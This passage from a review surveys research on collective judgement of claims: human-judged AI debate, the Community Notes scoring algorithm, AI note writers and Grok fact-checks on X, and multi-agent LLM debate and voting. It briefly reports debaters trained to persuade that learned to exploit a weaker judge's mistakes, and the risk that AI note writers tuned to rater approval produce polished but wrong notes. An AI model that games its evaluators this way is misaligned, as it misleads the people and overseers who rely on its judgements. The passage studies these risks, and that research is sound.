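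In Khan and colleagues' tests with model judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as single advisers did. The task suited debate because the answer was in a story, and a debater could expose a misleading argument by quoting the relevant passage. A single adviser could leave that passage out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

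The false side is more likely to win when the judge can't check the facts, when the true side's argument is long or technical, or when the false answer fits what the judge already believes. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, most people who started with a false belief about the general topic still chose the wrong answer about the specific statement after the debate, although their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

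Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and others in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' own tests with model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. They also describe work by Wells and others in which training debaters to persuade a weaker model improved that model's accuracy in mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit its mistakes.

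Even a good debate can make people less accurate if most of them start out right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate corrected 35% of wrong answers but turned 11% of right answers wrong. For Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, the rates were 43% and 13%. At either pair of rates, debate would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 76–77% of people were right beforehand. The threshold is 60% for a single AI that contradicts everyone, so debate is the safer way to introduce an opposing case. These rates are averages over particular sets of claims, and people who are right about easy claims may be harder to mislead.

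### From single judges to groups

Nearly all the evidence on debate comes from people who judged alone. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues approximated group judgments by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 46% and 65%.

These groups existed only in the analysis, which combined votes people had cast before any discussion. Among the same 216 people, individual accuracy rose by 13 points, while the accuracy of majority verdicts rose by 19. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, majority voting can enlarge a gain in this way when individual accuracy rises from below 50% to above it.

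Second, 127 people, including some of those 216, read a debate and then talked in chat rooms of two to four people, where a human coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their individual accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate and was 62% after the chat. During the chat, six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. The chat may not have helped because the debate had already given them most of the useful arguments. Every room read a debate first, so the experiment can't show whether debate improves on ordinary discussion.

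A trial of debate for groups would need to randomly assign whole groups to discuss a claim with or without reading a debate first. A third set of groups should get the verdict of an AI that gives its honest best answer, and a fourth should get the debaters' sources without the debate, in case the evidence alone helps. Members should answer privately at each stage.

The trial should also measure whether a debate makes group members err on the same claims, since they all read the same arguments. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from experiments in which 59% of people overall were right after the debate. The majority would be right 63% of the time if members' errors were independent, and 59% of the time if members always erred together. The observed figure was 63%, but with 72 groups its margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the result is consistent with either case.

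By the earlier calculation, detecting a ten-point gain would take about 350 groups per arm, or about 67 if each judged ten claims.

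## AI fact-checking in Community Notes and public threads

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the claims and recruited the groups. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, AI systems already write many of the notes that appear under misleading posts, and the chatbot Grok answers users who ask whether a post is true. Both activities leave large public records of what the AI wrote and how people responded.

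### How a note gets displayed

Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A volunteer contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with sources. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score, and if the score is high enough, X displays the note beneath the post for everyone. Until then, only contributors can see it.

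If the score were a simple average, whichever political camp supplied more raters would decide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by the Twitter staff who developed the algorithm, instead break each rating into four parts:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is how readily people rate notes as helpful in general. The algorithm has no data on anyone's politics, so it estimates viewpoints from past ratings, giving similar numbers to people who tend to like the same notes. In practice, these numbers correlate closely with left-right politics. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, so it accounts for praise that comes from a shared viewpoint. The remainder is the note's helpfulness score, and X displays the note if that score is at least 0.4.

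Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average rating | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 people, averaging 0.9 | 10 people, averaging 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 50 people, averaging 0.75 | 50 people, averaging 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The model gives note A a viewpoint of −0.4. The note's predicted rating is then 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 on the right, which matches the data. Note A has the higher average, but X displays only note B.

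### Agreement across viewpoints as a stand-in for accuracy

The formula may favour true notes even though it does not assess whether a note is true, because people on opposite sides seldom make the same politically motivated mistake. Requiring both sides to approve removes many partisan errors that an ordinary majority vote would leave in. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites experiments in which even fairly small, politically balanced crowds came close to the accuracy of professional fact-checkers. In a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% of those examined were entirely accurate.

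The method doesn't help with mistakes that both sides share. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. The method can also hide accurate notes. Note A in the example might be correct and well sourced, but deal with a subject where one side rejects the evidence. The 97% figure covers only the notes that researchers examined, so it doesn't measure how many false posts never got a note.

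Raters also have a reason to follow the crowd. Since September 2022, contributors have needed a record of rating notes in line with their eventual outcomes before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings before and after that change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

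Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, which would make ratings less independent and therefore less informative. But the same drop in correlation could mean that people had started to rate notes more fairly. Elon Musk also took over Twitter that October, so the new rule wasn't the only change.

Organised voting can also change a note's score. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note refuting a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status, though the evidence for it hadn't changed.

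### Letting AI write but not rate

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that people and AI systems should both write notes, while only people rate them. They argue that the public trusts Community Notes because of who rates the notes, not who writes them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025 under roughly this arrangement. The platform labels AI notes for raters and scores them by the same rules as notes written by people.

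The proposal also describes the main danger, which is that an AI trained on past ratings could learn to write polished notes that raters find helpful even when the notes are wrong. Raters are less likely to catch errors from an AI trained on their own preferences than from a careless volunteer. As one remedy, Li, De and colleagues suggest having two AIs debate a note's merits in front of the rater.

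### A field test with 108,169 ratings

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, Grok searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It declined to write notes for 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because there wasn't enough evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

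Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, which averaged roughly 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the analysis split raters into three political groups, left-leaning raters showed nearly the same preference. Among right-leaning raters, the AI's advantage shrank to about 0.01.

Only 13.1% of the AI's notes reached public display, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. Their AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes stay visible for longer, and the median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

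Having few ratings lowers a note's score even when the ratings are good. The algorithm applies a fixed penalty that pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome it. If everything else in the model stays fixed, the score is

score = (average rating above what the other terms predict) × *n* / (*n* + λ)

where *n* is the number of ratings and λ is the size of the penalty. Take an illustrative λ of 5 and two equally good notes, each rated 0.48 above prediction. With 51 ratings, the score is 0.44 and X displays the note. With 22, it is 0.39 and the note stays hidden.

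To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI's notes now averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a significant difference. The share of notes displayed was 2.4% for the AI and 1.9% for humans, which was not a significant difference. Both shares are low because discarding most of the ratings pulls the scores more strongly towards zero.

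A fairer comparison, limited to people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, shows a small advantage for AI. The notes tied in 71% of these comparisons, while raters favoured the AI note in 16% and the human note in 13%. The order in which they read the notes is unknown, and a note may seem less useful if it repeats what someone has just learned.

The tags that raters attached to their ratings are more informative about accuracy. Raters credited the AI's notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%). Among ratings below "helpful", they less often tagged the AI's notes as argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). But they tagged the two kinds of notes as incorrect about equally often (24% for the AI's and 23% for human notes). Raters seem to have preferred the AI's notes for their sources and tone, without finding fewer mistakes in them. The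 tags are opinions, however, and checking the notes against an independent answer key might reveal a difference that raters missed.

Raters were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (37% vs. 26%), often because the AI had corrected a joke. The AI's advantage was larger on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and negligible on posts about AI-generated content.

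### What AI writers have added

The daily number of newly displayed Community Notes was 86% higher in the 28 days up to 20 September 2026 than in the 28 days up to 1 September 2025, just before X admitted the first AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report this figure in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so the figure is the operator's own.

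Most AI notes come from the company's system, the Community Writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, though its notes received only 22% of raters' ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by AI.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but judging by their figures, other writers appear to have produced less. If the Community Writer's June share still held in September, then for every 100 notes displayed per day before AI writers arrived, 186 were displayed in September, and everyone else wrote 48% of them, or about 89. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so the human total must have been even lower. AI may have discouraged volunteers, but participation was already falling. *Grok is this true*, an Indicator article on chatbots and fact-checking,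 reports that Community Notes was in gentle decline before AI writers joined and that their arrival partly hid the decline.

The Community Writer is designed throughout to produce notes that raters agree are helpful. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. A version of Grok trained on earlier notes drafts the text, and another model rejects drafts that raters probably won't find helpful. After publication, a further model monitors the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three if it seems unlikely to succeed. X also limits how many notes an AI writer can publish each day based on its success rate, which is the number of displayed notes minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all the notes that count. A writer with a 10% rate may publish 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate may publish 500.

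These rules save volunteers' time and probably remove a lot of bad notes. They would also remove an accurate note if its first few raters disliked it, and they steer AI writers away from subjects the two sides can't agree on.

### Asking Grok

A user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer, usually within about a minute. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted nearly 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans.

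*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on the platform. About 77% of users made only one request, and 18% of requests were for verification. The median reply got 44 views and no likes or reposts. Grok may therefore inform the person who asked without doing much for others reading the thread.

People often question posts that Grok then rates as true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) sampled queries from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Across all the posts it answered about, it rated 40% true, 38% false and 20% mixed, and declined to judge the rest.

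Those are Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of the posts, and it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement makes it unlikely that Grok was answering at random, but two language models can make the same mistakes.

Professional fact-checkers provide a better test, although they often disagree with one another. In an early version of their paper, Renault and colleagues compared the bots with fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's replies matched a fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, significantly less often than fact-checkers matched one another (64.0%). Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, not through its replies on X, agreed with the fact-checkers more often. Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 version of the paper that used 188 posts. In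 that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

In the later figures, Grok-3 agreed with a professional about as often as another professional would. The 58% figure does not measure how often it was right, because the people marking it agreed so little with each other. Many disagreements may also have been mild. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts they both judged, but one said "true" and the other "false" on just 13.6%. The posts that people question on X are probably vaguer than the claims PolitiFact chooses to check, and a single expert's verdict is a poor standard for judging whether an AI rated them correctly.

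### Where the two systems overlap

Most posts that people ask Grok about never get a displayed note. In Wack and Warren's sample of 29,294 questioned posts, contributors had written a note on 15.6%, and X was displaying one on 3.3%. When a note did appear, the median delay after the first question to Grok was 7.3 hours. X displayed notes on only 7.0% of the posts that Grok called false and 1.6% of those it called true, so the two systems agree to some extent about which posts are misleading.

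Community Notes doesn't show readers notes confirming that a post is true. Contributors can write such notes, and they wrote 2,981 of them on the questioned posts, but X's scoring code excludes them from display however highly people rate them. Readers tend to be worse at recognising true news than false news, so a system that can only cast doubt on posts addresses the smaller part of the problem. Grok does confirm true posts, but usually only one person sees the confirmation.

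Grok may also reduce the supply of notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to project later participation in Community Notes. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short period from which to project a trend in a programme that was already shrinking. After accounting for each post's popularity and subject, Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a helpful note.

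### A trial that would measure readers' accuracy

None of these records shows whether readers as a group got better at telling true posts from false ones. Ratings measure what contributors thought of a note, and display rates measure how often the two sides agreed. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts drop by 46% after a note appears. That matters for the spread of falsehoods, but people would also share less if notes had made them wary of all posts. Even verdicts that are usually right about false claims may not help readers, as DeVerna and colleagues found with ChatGPT 3.5.

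To test whether AI fact-checks improve group accuracy, researchers could start with true and false posts on which several fact-checkers had independently agreed, then randomly choose which users see notes. It would be best to assign whole clusters of accounts that follow one another, because someone who sees a note may tell friends who don't. Some clusters would see no notes, some only human notes, some only AI notes, and some Grok's answer beneath the post. Another set could see notes that confirm true posts as well as notes that flag false ones.

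A few days later, everyone would privately rate the claims in true and false posts, including posts that never had a note. Researchers could then calculate discrimination and response bias, and check whether the majority in each cluster was right. The questions should be about a post's central claim, because Wojcik and colleagues detected effects when they asked people whether they agreed with what a post claimed, but not when they asked how accurate the post was.

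Posts without notes have to be included because a note on one post can change how people read the others. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Suppose a note lowers belief in a post by 20 points, and seeing notes around the site raises belief in every unlabelled post by 1.5 points. If X displays notes on 7% of false posts and 1.6% of true ones, the average changes in belief are

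- false posts: 0.07 × (−20) + 0.93 × 1.5 = 0.0 points
- true posts: 0.016 × (−20) + 0.984 × 1.5 = +1.2 points

A study of labelled posts alone would report a 20-point effect, and a study of all false posts would report none. The actual gap between belief in true and false posts would have widened by about 1.2 points. If people's individual scores on this gap have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each arm to detect a change that small, before any allowance for clustering. X could run a trial of that size much more easily than a university laboratory could.

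It isn't clear that anyone has run such a trial. Wack and Warren, writing in October 2026, describe a test of displayed confirmations as a next step, and the closest experiments each lack part of that design. Wojcik and colleagues found that survey participants randomly shown notes were less likely to agree with misleading claims, and that Twitter users who saw notes reshared the posts less. But their measure of understanding covered only potentially misleading posts, so it can't distinguish better judgement from general suspicion.

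In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The same verdict might therefore increase disagreement within a group.

In September 2025, Isolde Hegemann came closer to the conditions of a real feed by showing people a simulated one containing true and false political statements. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans engagement* (2025) explains that she randomised which posts carried a fact-check and what kind they carried. Fact-checks reduced engagement with false posts and increased it with true ones. Labels from AI and from Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading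 posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers did. However, engagement is only a rough guide to belief, because people also share things they find funny or outrageous. The experiment also measured individual responses, not group verdicts.

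## Groups made of AI agents

Developers also run groups made entirely of AI agents, which discuss a question and return one answer. These groups are easier to study than groups that include people, because a researcher can run the same group thousands of times and record how its members would have voted before any discussion. The main weakness of these groups is that their members often run on the same model, or on different models that make the same mistakes.

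### Debate and its baseline

The usual procedure is multi-agent debate:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the other answers.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may be the same as before.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. A decision rule, usually a majority vote, turns the final answers into a group verdict.

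Agents can change their minds freely, unlike the AIs that argue for assigned sides before a human judge.

The fair baseline for debate is a majority vote over the answers from step 1, which uses the same number of independent answers without discussion. Comparing debate with a single agent isn't enough, because voting alone can make a group more accurate than its members.

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) argued for debate after testing it with three copies of ChatGPT over two rounds. Debate solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On school maths problems, the figures were 85.0%, 81.0% and 77.0%, but the four-point lead over voting was within the margin of error. Debate also beat a single agent by 7 to 8 points on exam questions and on biographies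 of computer scientists, but the study did not report majority-vote results for those factual tests. Du and colleagues also describe cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still found the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not do.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting more systematically, using five agents and seven tests of maths, knowledge, common sense and other skills. In one version of debate, a central agent read all the answers and wrote the group's updated response each round. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tests, with the best result for each kind of debate.

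| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate without a central agent | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Debate with a central agent | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored highest for both models, but Qwen's gap is due to a single arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and the version of debate with the best overall average scored 76%. Without that test, the two methods are level at about 73% for Qwen, while voting still leads by about two points for Llama. Both are small models from 2024, and larger models may argue better.

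### Why talking may not help on average

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, an agent keeps a tally for each possible answer, and each answer it reads adds one to the tally. Its belief in the right answer is then

belief = (*a* + right answers read) / (*a* + *b* + all answers read)

where *a* and *b* are its starting tallies for the right answer and for everything else.

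Suppose *a* is 6 and *b* is 4, so every agent starts with a 60% belief in the right answer and gives that answer 60% of the time. An agent that reads five answers will find three right ones on average, which leaves its belief at 9/15, or 60%. Reading four right answers raises its belief to 67%, and reading only two lowers it to 53%. The average change across all possible outcomes is zero. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

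In this model, a group whose debate ends in unanimity is no more accurate than one agent, so it loses the benefit of majority voting.

The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, beliefs will drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues found that debate improved when they changed the procedure to give correct responses more influence than wrong ones.

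Agents respond to each other's reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the answers in other agents' messages from the reasoning. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning alone shifted an agent's preference about twice as far as the answer alone. But the reasoning an agent writes after reading those messages often comes too late to affect its decision. Batra and colleagues also made agents answer before writing anything. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 22% among those that changed their answer without seeing anyone else's.

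### Three agents, one effective vote

Debate gives agents more time to think as well as other agents' messages to read. To separate these effects, Batra and colleagues added a reflection condition, in which agents went through the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier answers. They tested three small open models, with three copies of one model in each group. The first two rows show the results after three rounds, in percentage points. The last two rows cover questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

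| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.2 |
| Wrong consensus, debate minus reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective voters after 12 rounds of debate | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Effective voters after 12 rounds of reflection | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.77 |

The number of effective voters comes from the formula used earlier for the panel of nine AI judges, here with three agents:

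effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' being right on the same questions. With ρ at 0.21, three agents are worth 2.1 independent voters. With ρ at 0.97, as for Qwen after 12 rounds of debate, they are worth 1.02.

The number measures how much an outsider learns from seeing three matching answers, which after a long debate is hardly more than from seeing one. A low number doesn't prove that debate made the verdicts worse, because three agents that pooled their knowledge perfectly would also all be right or all be wrong on each claim. For anyone who uses agreement as a sign of reliability, the answers from before the debate are a better guide.

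The debates mostly strengthened existing majorities. When a group started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time, depending on the model. When the original majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection.

The averages cover moral and safety questions as well as factual ones, and some answers are scored as right for meeting a target, such as refusing a harmful request. On the knowledge and reasoning questions alone, Qwen's majority accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.9% with debate. Llama's fell from 75.7% to 71.6%, and its rate of wrong consensus was 22.9% after debate versus 11.0% after reflection.

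### When some agents have read something false

Agents that search the web will sometimes bring false information to a debate. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to one, two or all three agents in a group. None of the agents was told to deceive. They compared each group with a majority vote among three agents that never communicated, where the same number had received the passage. The tests covered factual questions, moral judgements and pronoun puzzles that require common sense.

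Debate was never significantly better than the vote when one agent was misled, and on moral judgements it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. When two or three agents were misled, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points for GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. For Llama-3.3-70B, debate beat the vote on only some tasks and did worse on the pronoun puzzles.

Arithmetic explains why the direction changes. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time normally and 30% of the time after reading the false passage, and the agents' errors are independent. One group votes, while another talks until everyone adopts the answer of one randomly chosen member.

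| Misled agents | Majority vote right | Group that follows one member right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| One of three | 74% | 63% |
| Two of three | 43% | 47% |
| All three | 22% | 30% |

A majority vote protects a group from one misled agent but magnifies the error when most agents are misled. Debate weakens both effects because it lets one agent sway the rest.

Real debates went better than this example. With no misled agents, debate and voting were about equally accurate, and the largest gains were well above the eight points in the last row. True information also seems to have spread more easily than false information. On the pronoun puzzles, giving one agent a true passage produced 48–81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did 25–28% of the damage of giving it to all three.

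The misled agents disagreed with the others far more often than other agents did, so they had more chances to change another agent's answer. When two agents disagreed, a misled agent was no more likely than any other dissenter to have its answer adopted. Other agents adopted the misled agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Becker and colleagues used only passages that two AI checkers had confirmed as misleading, so these results cover the most effective misinformation. Even where debate helped, it didn't fully offset the effect of the false passage. Groups in which everyone had read the passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't.

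A remedy that took less computation was to add a sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under majority voting. When the passage was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy. Debate uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for majority voting. For the price of a debate, a developer could often collect many more independent answers.

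### When agents with the right answer give way

Debate can lower accuracy even without false passages. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) built ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of their majority votes before and after debate on three tests. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Debate among mixed models can help or hurt. On exam questions, a team with two Llama agents and one Mistral agent dropped from 51.8% to 43.6%, while a team with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

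Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reduce the switches from right to wrong and sometimes increased them.

Whether a minority can correct a majority depends partly on how capable the agents are. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents logic puzzles about players who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. The agents had to work out each player's role from what the players said. Agents in a correct majority ended the round with the right answer over 97% of the time. When most agents were wrong, two of the stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, ended up right in 34% and 30% of cases, respectively. In one team, the weaker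 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6% of cases.

Debate raised the share of these puzzles that the group solved completely from 17% to 69% with four players, and from 3% to 36% with eight. One reason for these large gains is that an agent can check another's argument step by step, as people could with the puzzle about Paul, Linda and John. Another is that the group's vote before debate was a weak baseline. On four-player puzzles, individual agents were right 35% of the time at the start, twice as often as their combined vote.

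The gains may not all come from the exchange of arguments. The debate had agents work through the puzzle one player at a time, and Wu and colleagues had no reflection condition to show how much agents would have gained from doing this on their own. A separate supervising model, such as GPT-5, also decided a player's role when the agents did not reach consensus.

Groups did better when they had more members, more accurate first answers and no clear majority at the start. Showing agents one another's confidence, changing the order of discussion and going through the puzzle twice made no significant difference. How useful debate is for true/false claims probably depends on whether an agent with the right answer can point to something the others can verify, such as a calculation or a quotation from a source.

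### Voting, consensus and judges

Developers can also change how the group reaches its verdict. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which end the discussion once enough agents agree. With groups of three Llama 3 8B agents, voting was 13.2 points better on average on reasoning tasks, and consensus was 2.8 points better on knowledge tasks.

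Voting's lead over consensus varied widely among the tests in the reasoning average. It was 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but only 0.2 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that is the closest of the tests to judging claims true or false. Voting groups also took more rounds of discussion, averaging 3.4 compared with 1.4 for consensus groups.

Approval voting, in which agents can vote for as many answers as they like, failed to produce a decision 59% of the time because agents often approved every answer. Two changes that preserved the agents' independence worked better. Having every agent draft an answer before discussion raised scores by up to 3.3 points, and limiting communication between agents raised them by up to 7.4 points.

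The definition of consensus matters when some agents are misled. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the last speaker's answer counted as the consensus. When one of the three agents was misled, voting was safer on moral judgements because the misled agent sometimes spoke last. When all three were misled, the consensus rule did at least as well as voting, perhaps because the last speaker had read the whole discussion.

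Adding a mediator or judge has had discouraging results in tests with an answer key. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, using a central agent brought average accuracy below that of a single agent for both models, Qwen and Llama. Much of Qwen's loss came from maths. On medical questions, Qwen's central agent was slightly more accurate than the vote, while Llama's was at least 12 points less accurate.

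Becker and colleagues tried a verifier, an extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral judgements by 7 points for one model and 8 for another. The criticism may have come too late to help, because the agents had already stated their answers.

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether solutions to problems were correct, with access to the reference answers. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. No debate between judges was as accurate as its strongest member working alone. Because the judges had the reference answers, the experiment tested their ability to check solutions against them more than their ability to work out what is true.

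### A rule for overturning the majority

A program may be able to tell from how a debate went that the majority is wrong. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions. The agents split 2–1 on 686 of them, and the lone agent was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). Always siding with the lone agent would therefore be wrong in about three-quarters of these splits, but siding with it only when it was right would raise overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

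Minority Sentinel estimates the chance that the lone agent is right, and overturns the majority when that chance is above a threshold. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the lone agent kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. The estimate comes from a set of decision trees trained on debates with known answers. The rule's value is

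net gain = (right reversals − wrong reversals) / all questions

It correctly overruled the majority 39 times and wrongly did so nine times, a net gain of 30 out of 1,754, or 1.71 percentage points. GPT-4o, acting as a judge that read the same debates, correctly overruled the majority 70 times but wrongly did so 94 times, a net loss of 1.37 points.

The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six sets of questions, using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With a single threshold, the gain was 1.08 points. The rule needs labelled training examples, and eight of its features require extra calls to GPT-4o, although the gain was still 1.43 points without those features. The gain is measured against the majority answer after debate, so it doesn't show whether debate plus the rule beats a simple vote on the first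 answers.

The figures also show that unanimous answers can be no more accurate than split ones. On 332 pronoun puzzles with two possible answers, the published totals imply that unanimous groups were right about 84% of the time and 2–1 majorities about 86%. A rule that examines only split votes can't catch the mistakes that all the agents agree on.

### Using agents in place of people

An experiment with 350 human groups per arm is expensive, so researchers may want to simulate the people instead. Shao's replay of the DeliData discussions tested how well this works. For each participant in 100 discussions, Shao created an agent that started with that person's first answer. The agents could speak or stay silent, and they never saw the human chat or the solution. They all ran on one DeepSeek model, in either its chat mode or its reasoning mode.

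| | All agreed on the right cards | All agreed on wrong cards | No full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Agents, chat mode | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Agents, chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Agents, reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% | 1% |

In reasoning mode, rewording the puzzle changed what the agents agreed on but not how often they agreed. When they agreed on an answer to the reworded puzzle, it was usually wrong, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

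The human row uses the same scoring rule as the 24% figure given earlier, which counts the last recorded answers of silent members. The human rate is above 50% under all the other scoring rules.

| Scoring rule for the human groups | Groups | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Last recorded answer of every member, including silent ones | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
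| Only answers that members submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

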